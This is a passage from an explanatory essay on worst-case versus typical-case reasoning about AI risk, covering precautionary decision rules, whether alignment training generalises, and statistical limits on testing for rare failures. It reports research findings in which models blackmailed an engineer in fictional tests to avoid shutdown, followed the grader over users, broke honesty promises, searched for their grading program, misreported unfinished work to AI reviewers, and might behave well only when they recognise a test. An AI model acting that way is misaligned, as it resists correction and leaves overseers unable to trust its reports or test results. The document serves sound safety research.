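Economists have also objected that maximin presupposes infinite risk aversion. Sunstein answers that this objection assumes people have probabilities for the possible outcomes. Milton Friedman held that they always do, since we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event. Sunstein replies that one could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labrador retrievers, and that this doesn't mean the dogs never face uncertainty.

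(Part of the dispute was about fairness rather than uncertainty. Harsanyi objected that a rule favouring the worst-off would give a scarce antibiotic to a dying cancer patient instead of someone it could restore to health. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), Rawls insisted that maximin as a standard of distribution and maximin as a rule for uncertainty are "two very different things".)

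### Gardiner's limited precautionary principle

Governments had meanwhile adopted a form of worst-case thinking called the *precautionary principle*, which is roughly the idea that uncertainty about a serious harm doesn't excuse inaction. Its versions differ in strength, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts two well-known ones. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread statement of 1998 goes further, calling for precautions even when nobody has fully established cause and effect and putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

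*A core precautionary principle* (2006), by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, restricts maximin to avoid objections like Harsanyi's. It applies the rule only to cases that meet Rawls's three conditions and a fourth, that the outcomes must be "realistic", so that only credible threats count. Gardiner gave the example of choosing between an option that yields either $100 or being shot and one that yields either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without knowing the probabilities, most people would take the second. He thought that climate change also met the conditions, partly because he considered the costs of stabilising emissions manageable.

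Sunstein disputes this last judgement because rapid cuts would raise energy prices and could increase poverty. He also notes that genetically modified crops, another of Gardiner's examples, now look badly outdated as a model example of uncertain catastrophe. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a few practices from navigation match our intuitions about caution better than Gardiner's single principle does.

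The restricted principle may also be trivial, because everybody would remove a possible catastrophe anyway if it meant giving up almost nothing. Sunstein thinks the real disputes are about precautions that require giving up a lot, which don't meet the principle's condition about small gains.

Even advocates of precaution disagree about which decision rule expresses it. In an example from Sven Ove Hansson, a lake is dying, and adding iron acetate might save it, be unnecessary or do no good. The chemical harms land animals that drink from the lake. Hansson scores the lake's death at −12 and the chemical's side effects at −5, so the worst outcome is −17 with treatment and −12 without it. Maximin therefore selects doing nothing, but minimax regret selects treatment, because the greatest regret is 5 with treatment and 7 without it. Hansson considers maximin the more precautionary rule, while other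 authors prefer minimax regret because it counts forgone benefits.

### Where to stop

Much depends on Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic. Suppose the developer drops it and adds two more states to the deployment table. In one, there is a pandemic that the deployed system would have stopped, so the payoffs are 100 for deploying now, 70 for restricted deployment and −200 for waiting. In the other, a malign system defeats the restrictions completely, so both kinds of deployment score −200 and waiting scores 0.

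Adding two unlikely scenarios has turned a case for waiting into a case against it. Every option now has a worst outcome of −200, so maximin can't rank them. Minimax regret puts waiting last, because its largest regret is 300, compared with 200 for both kinds of deployment. The Hurwicz rule selects immediate deployment for any α above zero, because the worst outcomes are equal and only the best ones differ.

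Waiting does have real dangers. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that forgoing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is no risk-free baseline, since about 170,000 people die every day. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, unless it kills everybody at once. Launching increases average life expectancy if the probability x of that disaster satisfies

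(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or x below about 97%. This is the breakeven formula again, with g = 1,360 and L = 40. If success added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33%.

Bostrom's model counts only people alive today, and he notes that counting future generations can justify very long delays if they reduce the risk of extinction. The model also compares launching immediately with never launching. A delay might give researchers time to make the system safer, which his later models allow for. The 97% figure undermines the assumption that waiting guarantees an acceptable outcome, but these limits mean it isn't a reason to accept such a risk.

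Someone therefore has to decide which possibilities belong on the list, which brings back part of the problem of unknown probabilities. Sunstein points out that dismissing a threat as unrealistic already involves judging its probability to be trivial. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness (2026)* identifies the same difficulty in proposals to protect any AI with a significant probability of being sentient. Researchers who are too uncertain to estimate that probability may also be unable to say whether it is significant.

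David Resnik tries to avoid the circle by asking whether a threat is *plausible*, rather than how probable it is. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would judge a hypothesis by criteria such as its coherence, explanatory power and similarity to known cases. By this test, there is more reason to list a malign system that evades its restrictions than a disaster with no described mechanism. But plausibility comes in degrees, and Resnik's criteria don't set a threshold.

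### Which conditions AI failures meet

Writers who apply these ideas to AI mostly agree that the possible outcomes are unacceptable. *AI Ethics*, from the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped, says the threat of serious damage is clearly enough for the precautionary principle to apply, but that the principle is unlikely to help much in judging AI developers. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal argument for regulating AI, relies on an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" from Sunstein's earlier work to argue that the worst case is bad enough to justify intervention without conclusive evidence of the threat.

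The absence of reliable probabilities is more debatable. Sunstein asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no basis for an answer. Yet he thinks that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare and that regulators can usually put some bounds on a risk. Reliable probabilities are much more likely to be missing for an unprecedented failure of a future system than for harmful chatbot answers, whose frequency researchers can estimate by sampling.

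Rawls's condition about small gains is the hardest to meet. Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would sacrifice "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety, and Bostrom's argument depends on gains of that kind. Someone who accepts either view can't use Rawls's conditions to defend a permanent ban on advanced AI.

A Rawlsian argument can still justify a smaller precaution than waiting. Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what would be lost by avoiding it. In the original table, restrictions improve the worst outcome of deployment from −200 to −50 and give up 30 if the system turns out to be safe. Compared with restrictions, waiting improves the worst outcome by another 50 but gives up 70 if the system is safe and 50 if it is merely faulty. A developer who could survive a loss of 50 but not one of 200 would have a Rawlsian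 reason to impose the restrictions but not to wait.

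## What is the case for relying on how models typically behave?

Developers have less need for rules for choosing without probabilities if experiments can show how AI systems behave. Many machine-learning researchers think experiments can show this, and that lessons from present systems will apply to later ones. Jacob Steinhardt argued for this view in the online discussion of Shlegeris's post. He expects most worst-case assumptions to make alignment impossible, but is more hopeful that many assumptions grounded in experiments will remain true as AI advances to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work.

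Steinhardt doesn't oppose worst-case assumptions in principle. His doctoral thesis was about them, and in one paper he made a few statistical assumptions and assumed the worst about the rest. But the statistical assumptions were unrealistic, and the method was too brittle in practice. When he wrote, Redwood Research was trying to make a language model withstand attackers' inputs. Steinhardt predicted that full protection would be impossible with the techniques of 2021, and that even a fairly restricted attacker would defeat any defence that kept the model accurate on ordinary tests. He still supported the project because he thought people would learn from trying.

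### The "no free lunch" theorems

Steinhardt is pessimistic because of the *no free lunch theorems*, which show that no learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. Suppose a program sees yes-or-no labels for ten of twenty items and must predict the other ten. If any labelling is possible, there are 2^10 = 1,024 ways to label those ten. Under one of them, all the program's predictions are wrong, and every program gets half its predictions right on average across all 1,024. Learning works only if some labellings are more likely than others.

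Christiano agreed that nobody can make good predictions in the worst case, but he answered that low *regret* in the worst case is still a sensible goal. Regret here is the number of extra mistakes a program makes compared with the best of some fixed set of rules. A standard method takes a weighted random vote among N rules and lowers the weight of those that err. Over T predictions, it guarantees

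expected regret ≤ √((T/2) ln N)

This guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses the labels. With 100 rules and 10,000 predictions, the program makes at most about 152 more mistakes than the best rule. But if the best rule is wrong half the time, the program can make about 5,150 mistakes and still meet the guarantee.

Such a guarantee is useful when mistakes do little harm, but not if any one of the 152 could be a catastrophe. Christiano hoped that ensuring a robot never deliberately murders its owner might be a similarly sensible worst-case goal, but he left open whether anyone could achieve it. He also accepted that solving existing problems and then trying the same thing tomorrow is generally more useful than worst-case regret bounds.

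Another participant argued that the theorems make worst-case optimality too easy to achieve, because if every method does equally badly in the worst case, even brute-force search is optimal. Steinhardt replied that he wanted an acceptable solution, and that the solution with the best worst case would usually be unacceptably bad. Assistant C was also unacceptable, because it refused every request.

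The theorems show that a learning system needs some assumption about the world, but not which one. Steinhardt himself thought it was fine to assume the worst about one particular feature of a system's environment.

### Agents that don't look for loopholes

In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner questioned a different part of the worst-case argument, the premise that something will search for the failure. He described a common design in which an AI considers possible plans and a *grader*, perhaps a simulation of human judgement, scores them. If the AI selects the highest-scoring plan, it will probably find one that fools the grader, for the reasons Garrabrant gave. Turner considered this design doomed because he doubted that anybody could build a grader that could withstand the search.

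But he blamed the design rather than any inherent difficulty of alignment. The design pairs an AI that tries to trick its grader with a grader that tries not to be tricked, so the two parts work against each other.

Turner's alternative is an agent that has learned values through training. He defines a value as an influence on decisions that favours certain plans in certain contexts. An agent that values sweets will tend to think of plans for getting sweets and then carry them out. It has no reason to look for a fake sweet that would trigger the same influence more strongly, because it isn't trying to maximise a score.

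An agent's values can be unreliable in some situations. Turner imagines a kind man who becomes abusive whenever he enters one holiday home. If he knows this about himself and isn't already there, he will stay away and try to fix the problem. His kindness has to hold only in the situations he gets into, not in every possible one, and his planning keeps him out of the worst ones.

Critics replied that instilling exactly the right values is as unrealistic as building a perfect grader, and that an agent with the wrong values would compete with people for resources instead of manipulating an imperfect grader. They also pointed out that any capable system selects strongly among plans, however it works internally, so someone still has to explain why it would select good ones. Turner answered that the values needn't be perfect, because an AI with an ordinary decent person's values might do about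 as well as one with the values that person would hold after ideal reflection.

His argument removes the need for a grader that withstands every input, but it holds only if training produces roughly the right values. Whether it does is partly a question for experiments.

### Scaled-up versions of today's models

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025) expects future systems to be, to a significant extent, scaled-up versions of current ones. If he is right, researchers can develop and test safety methods on the models they already have. Barak also doubts that a method will work on later models if it shows no sign of working on current ones. By that standard, a proposal would still need some experimental evidence even if Christiano's search for failure stories on paper found none.

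Barak nevertheless wants very high reliability. He thinks a model should follow its specification even when an adversary supplies part of the input, and that developers should be able to add as many "nines" of reliability as the stakes require. Commercial aviation has seven nines, with about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but airlines took 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre roughly a hundredfold. Even seven nines would allow one failure in ten million, the same rate as Assistant B's. Barak acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to make AI this reliable.

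He considers detection more important than refusal for the most dangerous misuse. Someone seeking help with a weapon has to get past a model's refusals only once, but has to go unnoticed on every query. If a monitor had an independent 10% chance of flagging each query, the chance of making 50 queries unnoticed would be about 0.5%. Repeated use made a disaster with Assistant B almost certain, but here it helps the defender, as long as somebody acts on the warning in time.

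Steinhardt, Turner and Barak all assume that good behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations. For Turner, this means a model's values keep guiding it on unfamiliar tasks. Steinhardt's and Barak's arguments also depend on the separate claim that safety methods carry over from today's models to more capable ones.

### No data from superintelligent systems

Geoffrey Irving doubts that anyone should count on either kind of carry-over. He was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute and co-founded Resolution, which works on aligning superintelligence. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said all the companies' evidence comes from systems that are not superintelligent. He expects an abrupt change once systems pass human ability, because people will no longer understand the work well enough to supervise it. Training could then reward work that merely looks good.

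He compares this to training a Go program against a single weak opponent. The program soon learns tricks that beat that opponent and then loses badly to strong players.

Irving's other example comes from Sparrow, a model he worked on at DeepMind around 2022. The team had trained it mainly to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist answers. After they trained it to write poetry too, it still avoided racism when answering questions, but it was "very happy to write incredibly horrible poetry about racism".

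The interviewer objected that a much more capable model would surely apply the same rule to poems. Irving thought better models probably do generalise better, but not well enough to rely on. Anthropic's model Fable had recently refused to answer his question about a rental contract, apparently mistaking it for a cyberattack. That is weaker evidence than Sparrow, since the mistake was harmless and on the side of caution.

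Irving thinks nobody knows whether the change will go well or badly. A model that is good enough when it passes human ability might help supervise its own training and become better still, while a slightly worse one might exploit errors in its training more and more.

### When alignment training carries over

The Sparrow pattern recurred in much more capable models. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models to be harmless, it used nearly all chat conversations. The models behaved well in chat, but when they acted as *agents*, using software tools, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to the scarcity of agent examples in the harmlessness training.

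They tried several ways of closing it. The main test put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. (A *token* is a word or part of a word.)

| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
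| More examples with reasoning | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising a person with an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice examples looked much less like the test than the other examples did, yet training on them was as effective as 28 times as much training on test-like cases. The model trained on them also did best on separate automated audits for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on test-like cases improved results on the test but not on the audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

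In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Anthropic's constitution (its statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about AIs behaving well. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefit lasted through later *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.

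These results are good evidence for treating a trained model's behaviour on unfamiliar tests as a fair sample of its behaviour elsewhere. They also show that the tests have to be unfamiliar, because a developer who looked only at scores on cases resembling the test could not have distinguished a broad improvement from a narrow one.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide evidence that training methods can carry over to larger models. They had AI agents develop methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. This supports Barak's expectation over a modest range, for problems that researchers already know how to measure. The results don't extend to the systems Irving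 worries about, whose work people couldn't reliably judge.

### When it doesn't

Other experiments suggest that this carry-over is fragile. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so some of its good behaviour may have depended on the name. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training on examples of good behaviour could still learn different values, depending on which documents they had trained on beforehand.

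OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports more discouraging results from training models on documents about either aligned or misaligned AIs. Documents about misaligned AIs made behaviour worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. On more realistic tests, models trained on the two kinds of document scored about the same.

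This seems to conflict with the lasting benefit that Kutasov and colleagues found. The results may differ because their later reinforcement learning itself targeted harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's later training targeted reasoning. The documents and models differed too, so the comparison is inconclusive.

Kutasov and colleagues warn that good behaviour learned from training on test-like cases "might not generalize well out-of-distribution", that is, to situations unlike those in training. Their more successful methods also depended heavily on the quality of the examples. When they skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%.

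A model's training can fail to carry over to new tasks without the model being an opponent. Sparrow wrote racist poetry, but it wasn't seeking opportunities to do so. A sample of its poems would have revealed these failures, and more varied training might have prevented them. To justify treating a model as an opponent, we need evidence that it adapts its behaviour to whoever is judging it.

### Learning to please the grader

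A model can score well because it does what its developers intend, or because it works out what the grader will reward. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers intend, the model behaves the same way in both cases. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by changing what a model has learned about its grader.

They train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The documents for one copy describe a grader that rewards a certain coding style, f, and users who prefer the opposite style. The documents for the other copy reverse the preferences. The researchers then give both copies the same programming tasks and calculate

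gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer not-f) − R(grader prefers not-f, users prefer f)

where R is the share of answers in style f. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader more than the users. Documents about the grader alone would not be enough, because a model that learned what the grader likes might reasonably infer that users like it too. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which group each model was trying to please.

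They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. The model's tendency to follow the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, rose during the run. Comparisons that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

Another test involved honesty. The model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

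| Version of o3 | Promise broken when the documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Promise broken when they say it rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had trained on any documents, so their main effect was to make it honest when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. A developer who tested the model while it held that belief would estimate a 9% rate of broken promises, but the rate would be almost ten times higher when the model expected a reward for completing the task.

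These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures aren't estimates for the released model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. This suggests that reinforcement learning won't always produce a strong preference for the grader, though the work was one person's course project on a different model and doesn't refute the o3 result.

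Still, this is the strongest evidence against Turner's hope for agents that pursue good outcomes without optimising for anybody's evaluation, because continued training in this run pushed the model toward optimising for the grader. Højmark and colleagues also found that versions of o3 searched for the grading program or opened it in up to a third of attempts on their tests for reward-seeking.

### Why such a habit might spread

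Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) sets out a mathematical framework that breaks down the pressures in reinforcement learning that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* proposes the same hypothesis and describes an earlier toy model in which seeking reward could come to dominate even if it was very rare at first, as long as the training was varied enough.

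A simplified example shows why variety in training tasks could matter. Suppose a strategy's weight doubles with every 100 training examples on which it succeeds, and there are 1,000 examples in total. If they all involve the same task, a habit suited to that task doubles ten times, and so does the general strategy of working out what the grader wants. If the general strategy started out 500 times rarer than the habit, it stays 500 times rarer. If the examples are instead split equally among ten tasks, each with its own habit, each habit doubles only once, while the general strategy still doubles ten times. The general strategy then gains on each habit by a factor of 512, which is enough to catch up.

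Varied training would strengthen a general tendency to do what developers intend if every grader rewarded it. This may be why Kutasov and colleagues found that a model's behaviour as an agent improved faster when they added descriptions of unused tools and more complex instructions to its chat-based safety training. But wherever a grader makes mistakes, a model that seeks reward scores better than one that does what the developers wanted. More varied training with flawed graders could therefore make reward-seeking more common, even while it improves behaviour on ordinary tests.

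### A typical draw or a possible opponent

Shlegeris's contrast between gradient descent and an adversary still holds here, because gradient descent does not search for harmful models. But it can produce a model that searches for ways to score well, and such a model acts as an adversary to any reviewer it can fool. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI agents whose reports convinced AI reviewers that unfinished work was complete. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer had been told to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred.

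The results from Kutasov and Chen support an average-case assumption for known problems that reviewers can recognise, provided that the tests are unfamiliar and the model's behaviour doesn't depend on what it expects a grader to reward. The o3 results undermine the second condition. They favour a worst-case assumption about any grader flaw the model could find, because ordinary sampling would underestimate how often the model would exploit it.

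The misbehaviour seen in current models doesn't justify assuming that a model will do as much harm as it can. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* calls this misbehaviour "still somewhat incoherent", though increasingly directed at performing well in training and tests. A model that wants approval for its own sake should behave well when a competent grader is watching. A model that wants approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals, has no reason to keep behaving well once graders lose their power over it. Højmark and colleagues' method can't distinguish these two motives, because a supervised model with either one follows the grader.

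## Can testing show that a catastrophic failure is rare enough?

A developer who tests for a catastrophic failure hopes never to see one, and then has to work out how much the clean record proves. Suppose that each test is an independent draw from the conditions of real use, and that the model fails each one with probability p. The chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn reaches about 3. If the model passes every test, the developer can say with 95% confidence that

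p ≤ 3/n

because a model with a higher failure rate would have had at least a 95% chance of failing somewhere. (For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.) Showing that a failure happens less than once in a hundred uses takes 300 clean tests. Showing that it happens less than once in a billion takes three billion.

A model that fails once in a million uses has a 37% chance of passing a million tests without a failure. Over a billion requests, it would fail about a thousand times. In general, showing that a model will fail no more than once on average over its future uses takes about three times as many failure-free tests as there will be uses.

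The calculation also assumes that somebody recognises every failure. With chatbots, the judge is often another language model. If it misses half of all failures at random, the limit doubles to 6/n. If it always misses one kind of failure, no number of clean tests can put an upper limit on how often that kind occurs.

### Aircraft software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered flight software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. They calculated that software that just met this limit would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing. Testers would have to wait more than a million years to see a single failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

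They also tried to predict a program's reliability from how it improved as programmers fixed bugs. For one program, they estimated that 23 fixes would make it reliable enough, but that finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the problem from the observer's beliefs. If an observer starts with no idea of the failure rate and the system runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

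t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a thousand hours of testing without a failure, there is an even chance of a failure within the next thousand hours. To conclude from the same test that the system has an even chance of running another million hours without failure, an observer more or less has to believe it is that reliable before the test begins.

A good record with earlier products is only modest evidence that a new one will meet its target. If all ten of a company's previous systems met their target, and the observer knows nothing else, the probability that the next one will is 11/12, or about 92%.

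Running billions of tests is easier for chatbots than for flight software, because a company that answers a billion requests a day already has enough computers to run three billion test requests in three days. But an agent that works on each task for a day would need three billion days of running time for the same number of tests, split among however many copies the company can run. Butler and Finelli also warned that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it.

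### Conservative Bayesian inference

Littlewood and Strigini's observer started from ignorance, but real assessors usually know something about a system before they test it. In Bayesian statistics, they express this knowledge as a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and update it on the test results. Few experts can confidently state a whole distribution, so *conservative Bayesian inference* uses only the beliefs that an expert is willing to state. As *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains, the method then finds the least support that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give to a claim of reliability. This resembles Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, with a set of priors in place of their set of distributions.

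Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, work through a small case. An expert is 99% sure that a system's failure rate is below 0.0005, and won't say anything more. The least favourable prior puts 99% of the probability on a rate of 0.0005 and the other 1% on a system that always fails. The chance that the next use fails is then

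0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0105

Almost all of this comes from the 1% of doubt. Before any testing, an expert cannot claim a failure rate lower than the probability that they are wrong, so to claim a rate of one in a billion, they would need to be more than 99.9999999% sure that the true rate is even lower.

Testing helps quickly at first. Fifty clean tests rule out a system that always fails, so the least favourable prior now puts the 1% on a failure rate of about one in 50. That rate is high enough to do damage, but a system with it would still pass all 50 tests about 36% of the time. The chance that the next use fails drops to 0.000573.

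Further clean tests bring the figure closer to 0.0005 but never below it, because the expert has said nothing about how likely lower rates are. If the expert also gives some probability, however small, that the system has no faults, enough clean tests can support a claim of an arbitrarily low failure rate. Bishop and colleagues think experts could reasonably hold such a belief about a very simple, formally verified program. That belief is much harder to defend for a language model that gives almost any text some tiny probability.

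The least favourable prior also depends on which measure of reliability is being assessed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, warns that using the least favourable prior for one measure to assess another makes the result too optimistic. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) therefore derives separate worst cases for the probability that software will run without failure in future.

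### Getting more out of each test

A pass-or-fail result gives little information when nearly every test is a pass. Researchers can learn more by sending a model the same request many times and estimating the probability of a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the request's *elicitation probability*. They found that the highest elicitation probability among n requests tends to grow in a regular way:

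−ln(highest probability) ≈ C × n^(−c)

where C and c are constants that the researchers fit to the data. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has one of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase, the most dangerous of 10,000 requests will have a probability of about one in 460, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about one in 60. A developer could predict a serious problem without having seen a single harmful answer.

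Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested this with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the curve to the ten highest probabilities in a small sample and compared the forecast with results from a much larger sample. When they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 34% of forecasts of the highest probability were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

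Most of these forecasts used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because it takes little compute to calculate. But a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues instead sampled full answers and checked them for a keyword, and the forecasts remained fairly accurate.

The method of Angell and colleagues makes full answers cheaper to study. They use *importance sampling*, which draws samples from a process that fails often and then corrects for the difference. First they make an unsafe version of a model by *activation steering*, which means adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become more likely. They then sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by the ratio

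(probability that the original model gives this answer) / (probability that the unsafe version gives it)

The average of these weights, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates how often the original model would give a harmful answer. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer half the time, and each of those answers is 5,000 times less likely to come from the original. Among 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 250 will be harmful, and each counts as 1/5,000 of a failure, so the estimated failure rate is one in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers from the original model instead would give only about a 5% chance of seeing even one failure.

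A badly chosen unsafe version gives erratic estimates, so Angell and colleagues search for a good one. They vary how strongly they steer the model, how much of the original they mix in, and how many words the unsafe version writes before the original takes over. They tested the method on five small open models and 313 harmful requests, comparing 1,000 weighted samples per request with 10,000 ordinary ones. Overall, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for similar accuracy.

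That comparison can't confirm estimates far below one in 10,000, because 10,000 ordinary samples will usually contain no failures that rare. The earlier one-in-a-million figure for Phi-4 is therefore reliable only if the method also works for failures too rare to check this way. If the original model can fail in a way that the unsafe version almost never does, the estimate will usually be too low, and the error won't be visible in the samples. The method also needs access to a model's weights, and Angell and colleagues haven't yet tried it on models that reason at length or on long conversations.

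*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does without the model's weights by splitting a rare event into a chain of more common ones. The method samples prompts, keeps those whose answers come closest to the failure, generates variations on them, and repeats with a stricter threshold. If one in ten of the prompts at each stage passes that stage's threshold, then after four stages the estimated probability of failure is one in 10,000, although no stage involved an event rarer than one in ten.

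Eshra and colleagues applied this to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 answers for an estimate. The failures were extremely long answers and, for the open models, endless repetition, both of which a program can score. The prompts were strings of words from an artificial distribution, and they call their results "controlled reference measures", not estimates of how often the failures would happen in real use.

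### Searching for the worst case

*Red-teaming* means having people or programs look for inputs that make a model fail. In *adversarial training*, developers then retrain the model on those inputs until they no longer cause failures. These methods are the usual practical substitute for a worst-case guarantee, but a search that finds no failures doesn't prove that none exist.

If a red team makes k independent attempts and all of them fail, 3/k is an upper limit on the success rate of its method. Ten thousand failed attempts show that the method succeeds less than about once in 3,300 tries, but they set no limit for a different method. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* makes a similar point about adversarial training: users may stumble on inputs that the red team never considered, or search for them with more resources than the red team had.

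Retraining also tends to remove the failures that are easiest to find and leave the others. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same pattern in ordinary debugging. After 40 failures of a command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. The program was improving, but each improvement took longer, and any repair could introduce a new fault.

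The Redwood Research project that Steinhardt discussed was an early attempt to make adversarial training highly reliable. The team trained a filter to block story continuations in which somebody gets hurt. In 2022, they reported that adversarial training had roughly doubled the time people needed to get such a continuation past the filter, but people could still do it.

Searches for dangerous abilities have the same weakness. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a hacking test in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of a certain kind. With better tools, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The first result was a lower bound on what the model could do, and reading it as an upper bound would have badly underestimated the model.

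When the danger is misuse by people, a failed search can still be good evidence if the testers are better at searching than any attacker. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers can have advantages over attackers, such as a version of the model without safety training or permission to retrain it. Testers lose these advantages if somebody steals or publishes the weights. If the danger is the model acting on its own, being better than human attackers isn't enough, because the model may be better at using its abilities than the testers are at drawing them out.

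### When tests differ from real use

Even billions of clean tests limit the failure rate only for the distribution they came from. Suppose real use can make any condition at most k times as likely as it was in testing. The limit after n clean tests rises from 3/n to 3k/n. With three billion clean tests and k = 10,000, a limit of one in a billion becomes one in 100,000. If people use the model in conditions that the tests could never have included, no value of k is large enough and the tests give no limit.

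Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody could predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another. Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution. They suggest using records of past use to make the two distributions roughly match, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that people may find new uses for a model as it improves.

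A small number of attackers can determine the overall failure rate. *SCARCE* (2026) poses the problem of estimating that rate when a fraction η of users are adversarial. If ordinary requests fail with probability p and adversarial ones with probability a, the overall rate is

(1 − η)p + ηa

If attackers send one request in 100,000 (η) and 10% of their attacks succeed (a), the model fails on average at least once in a million requests, however safe it is for everybody else. More tests on ordinary requests would only improve the estimate of p, the failure rate on those requests. Both η and a can also rise suddenly if somebody publishes a working attack.

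A model that recognises tests causes a different problem, because the tests can look exactly like real use to the people who wrote them. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability q when it believes the situation is real, and never when it believes it is being tested. If it recognises a fraction r of tests and never mistakes real use for a test, its failure rate in testing is

(1 − r)q

With r = 99%, testing understates the real failure rate by a factor of 100. A developer who knew r could correct for this, but a model that hides its misbehaviour may also hide which tests it has recognised.

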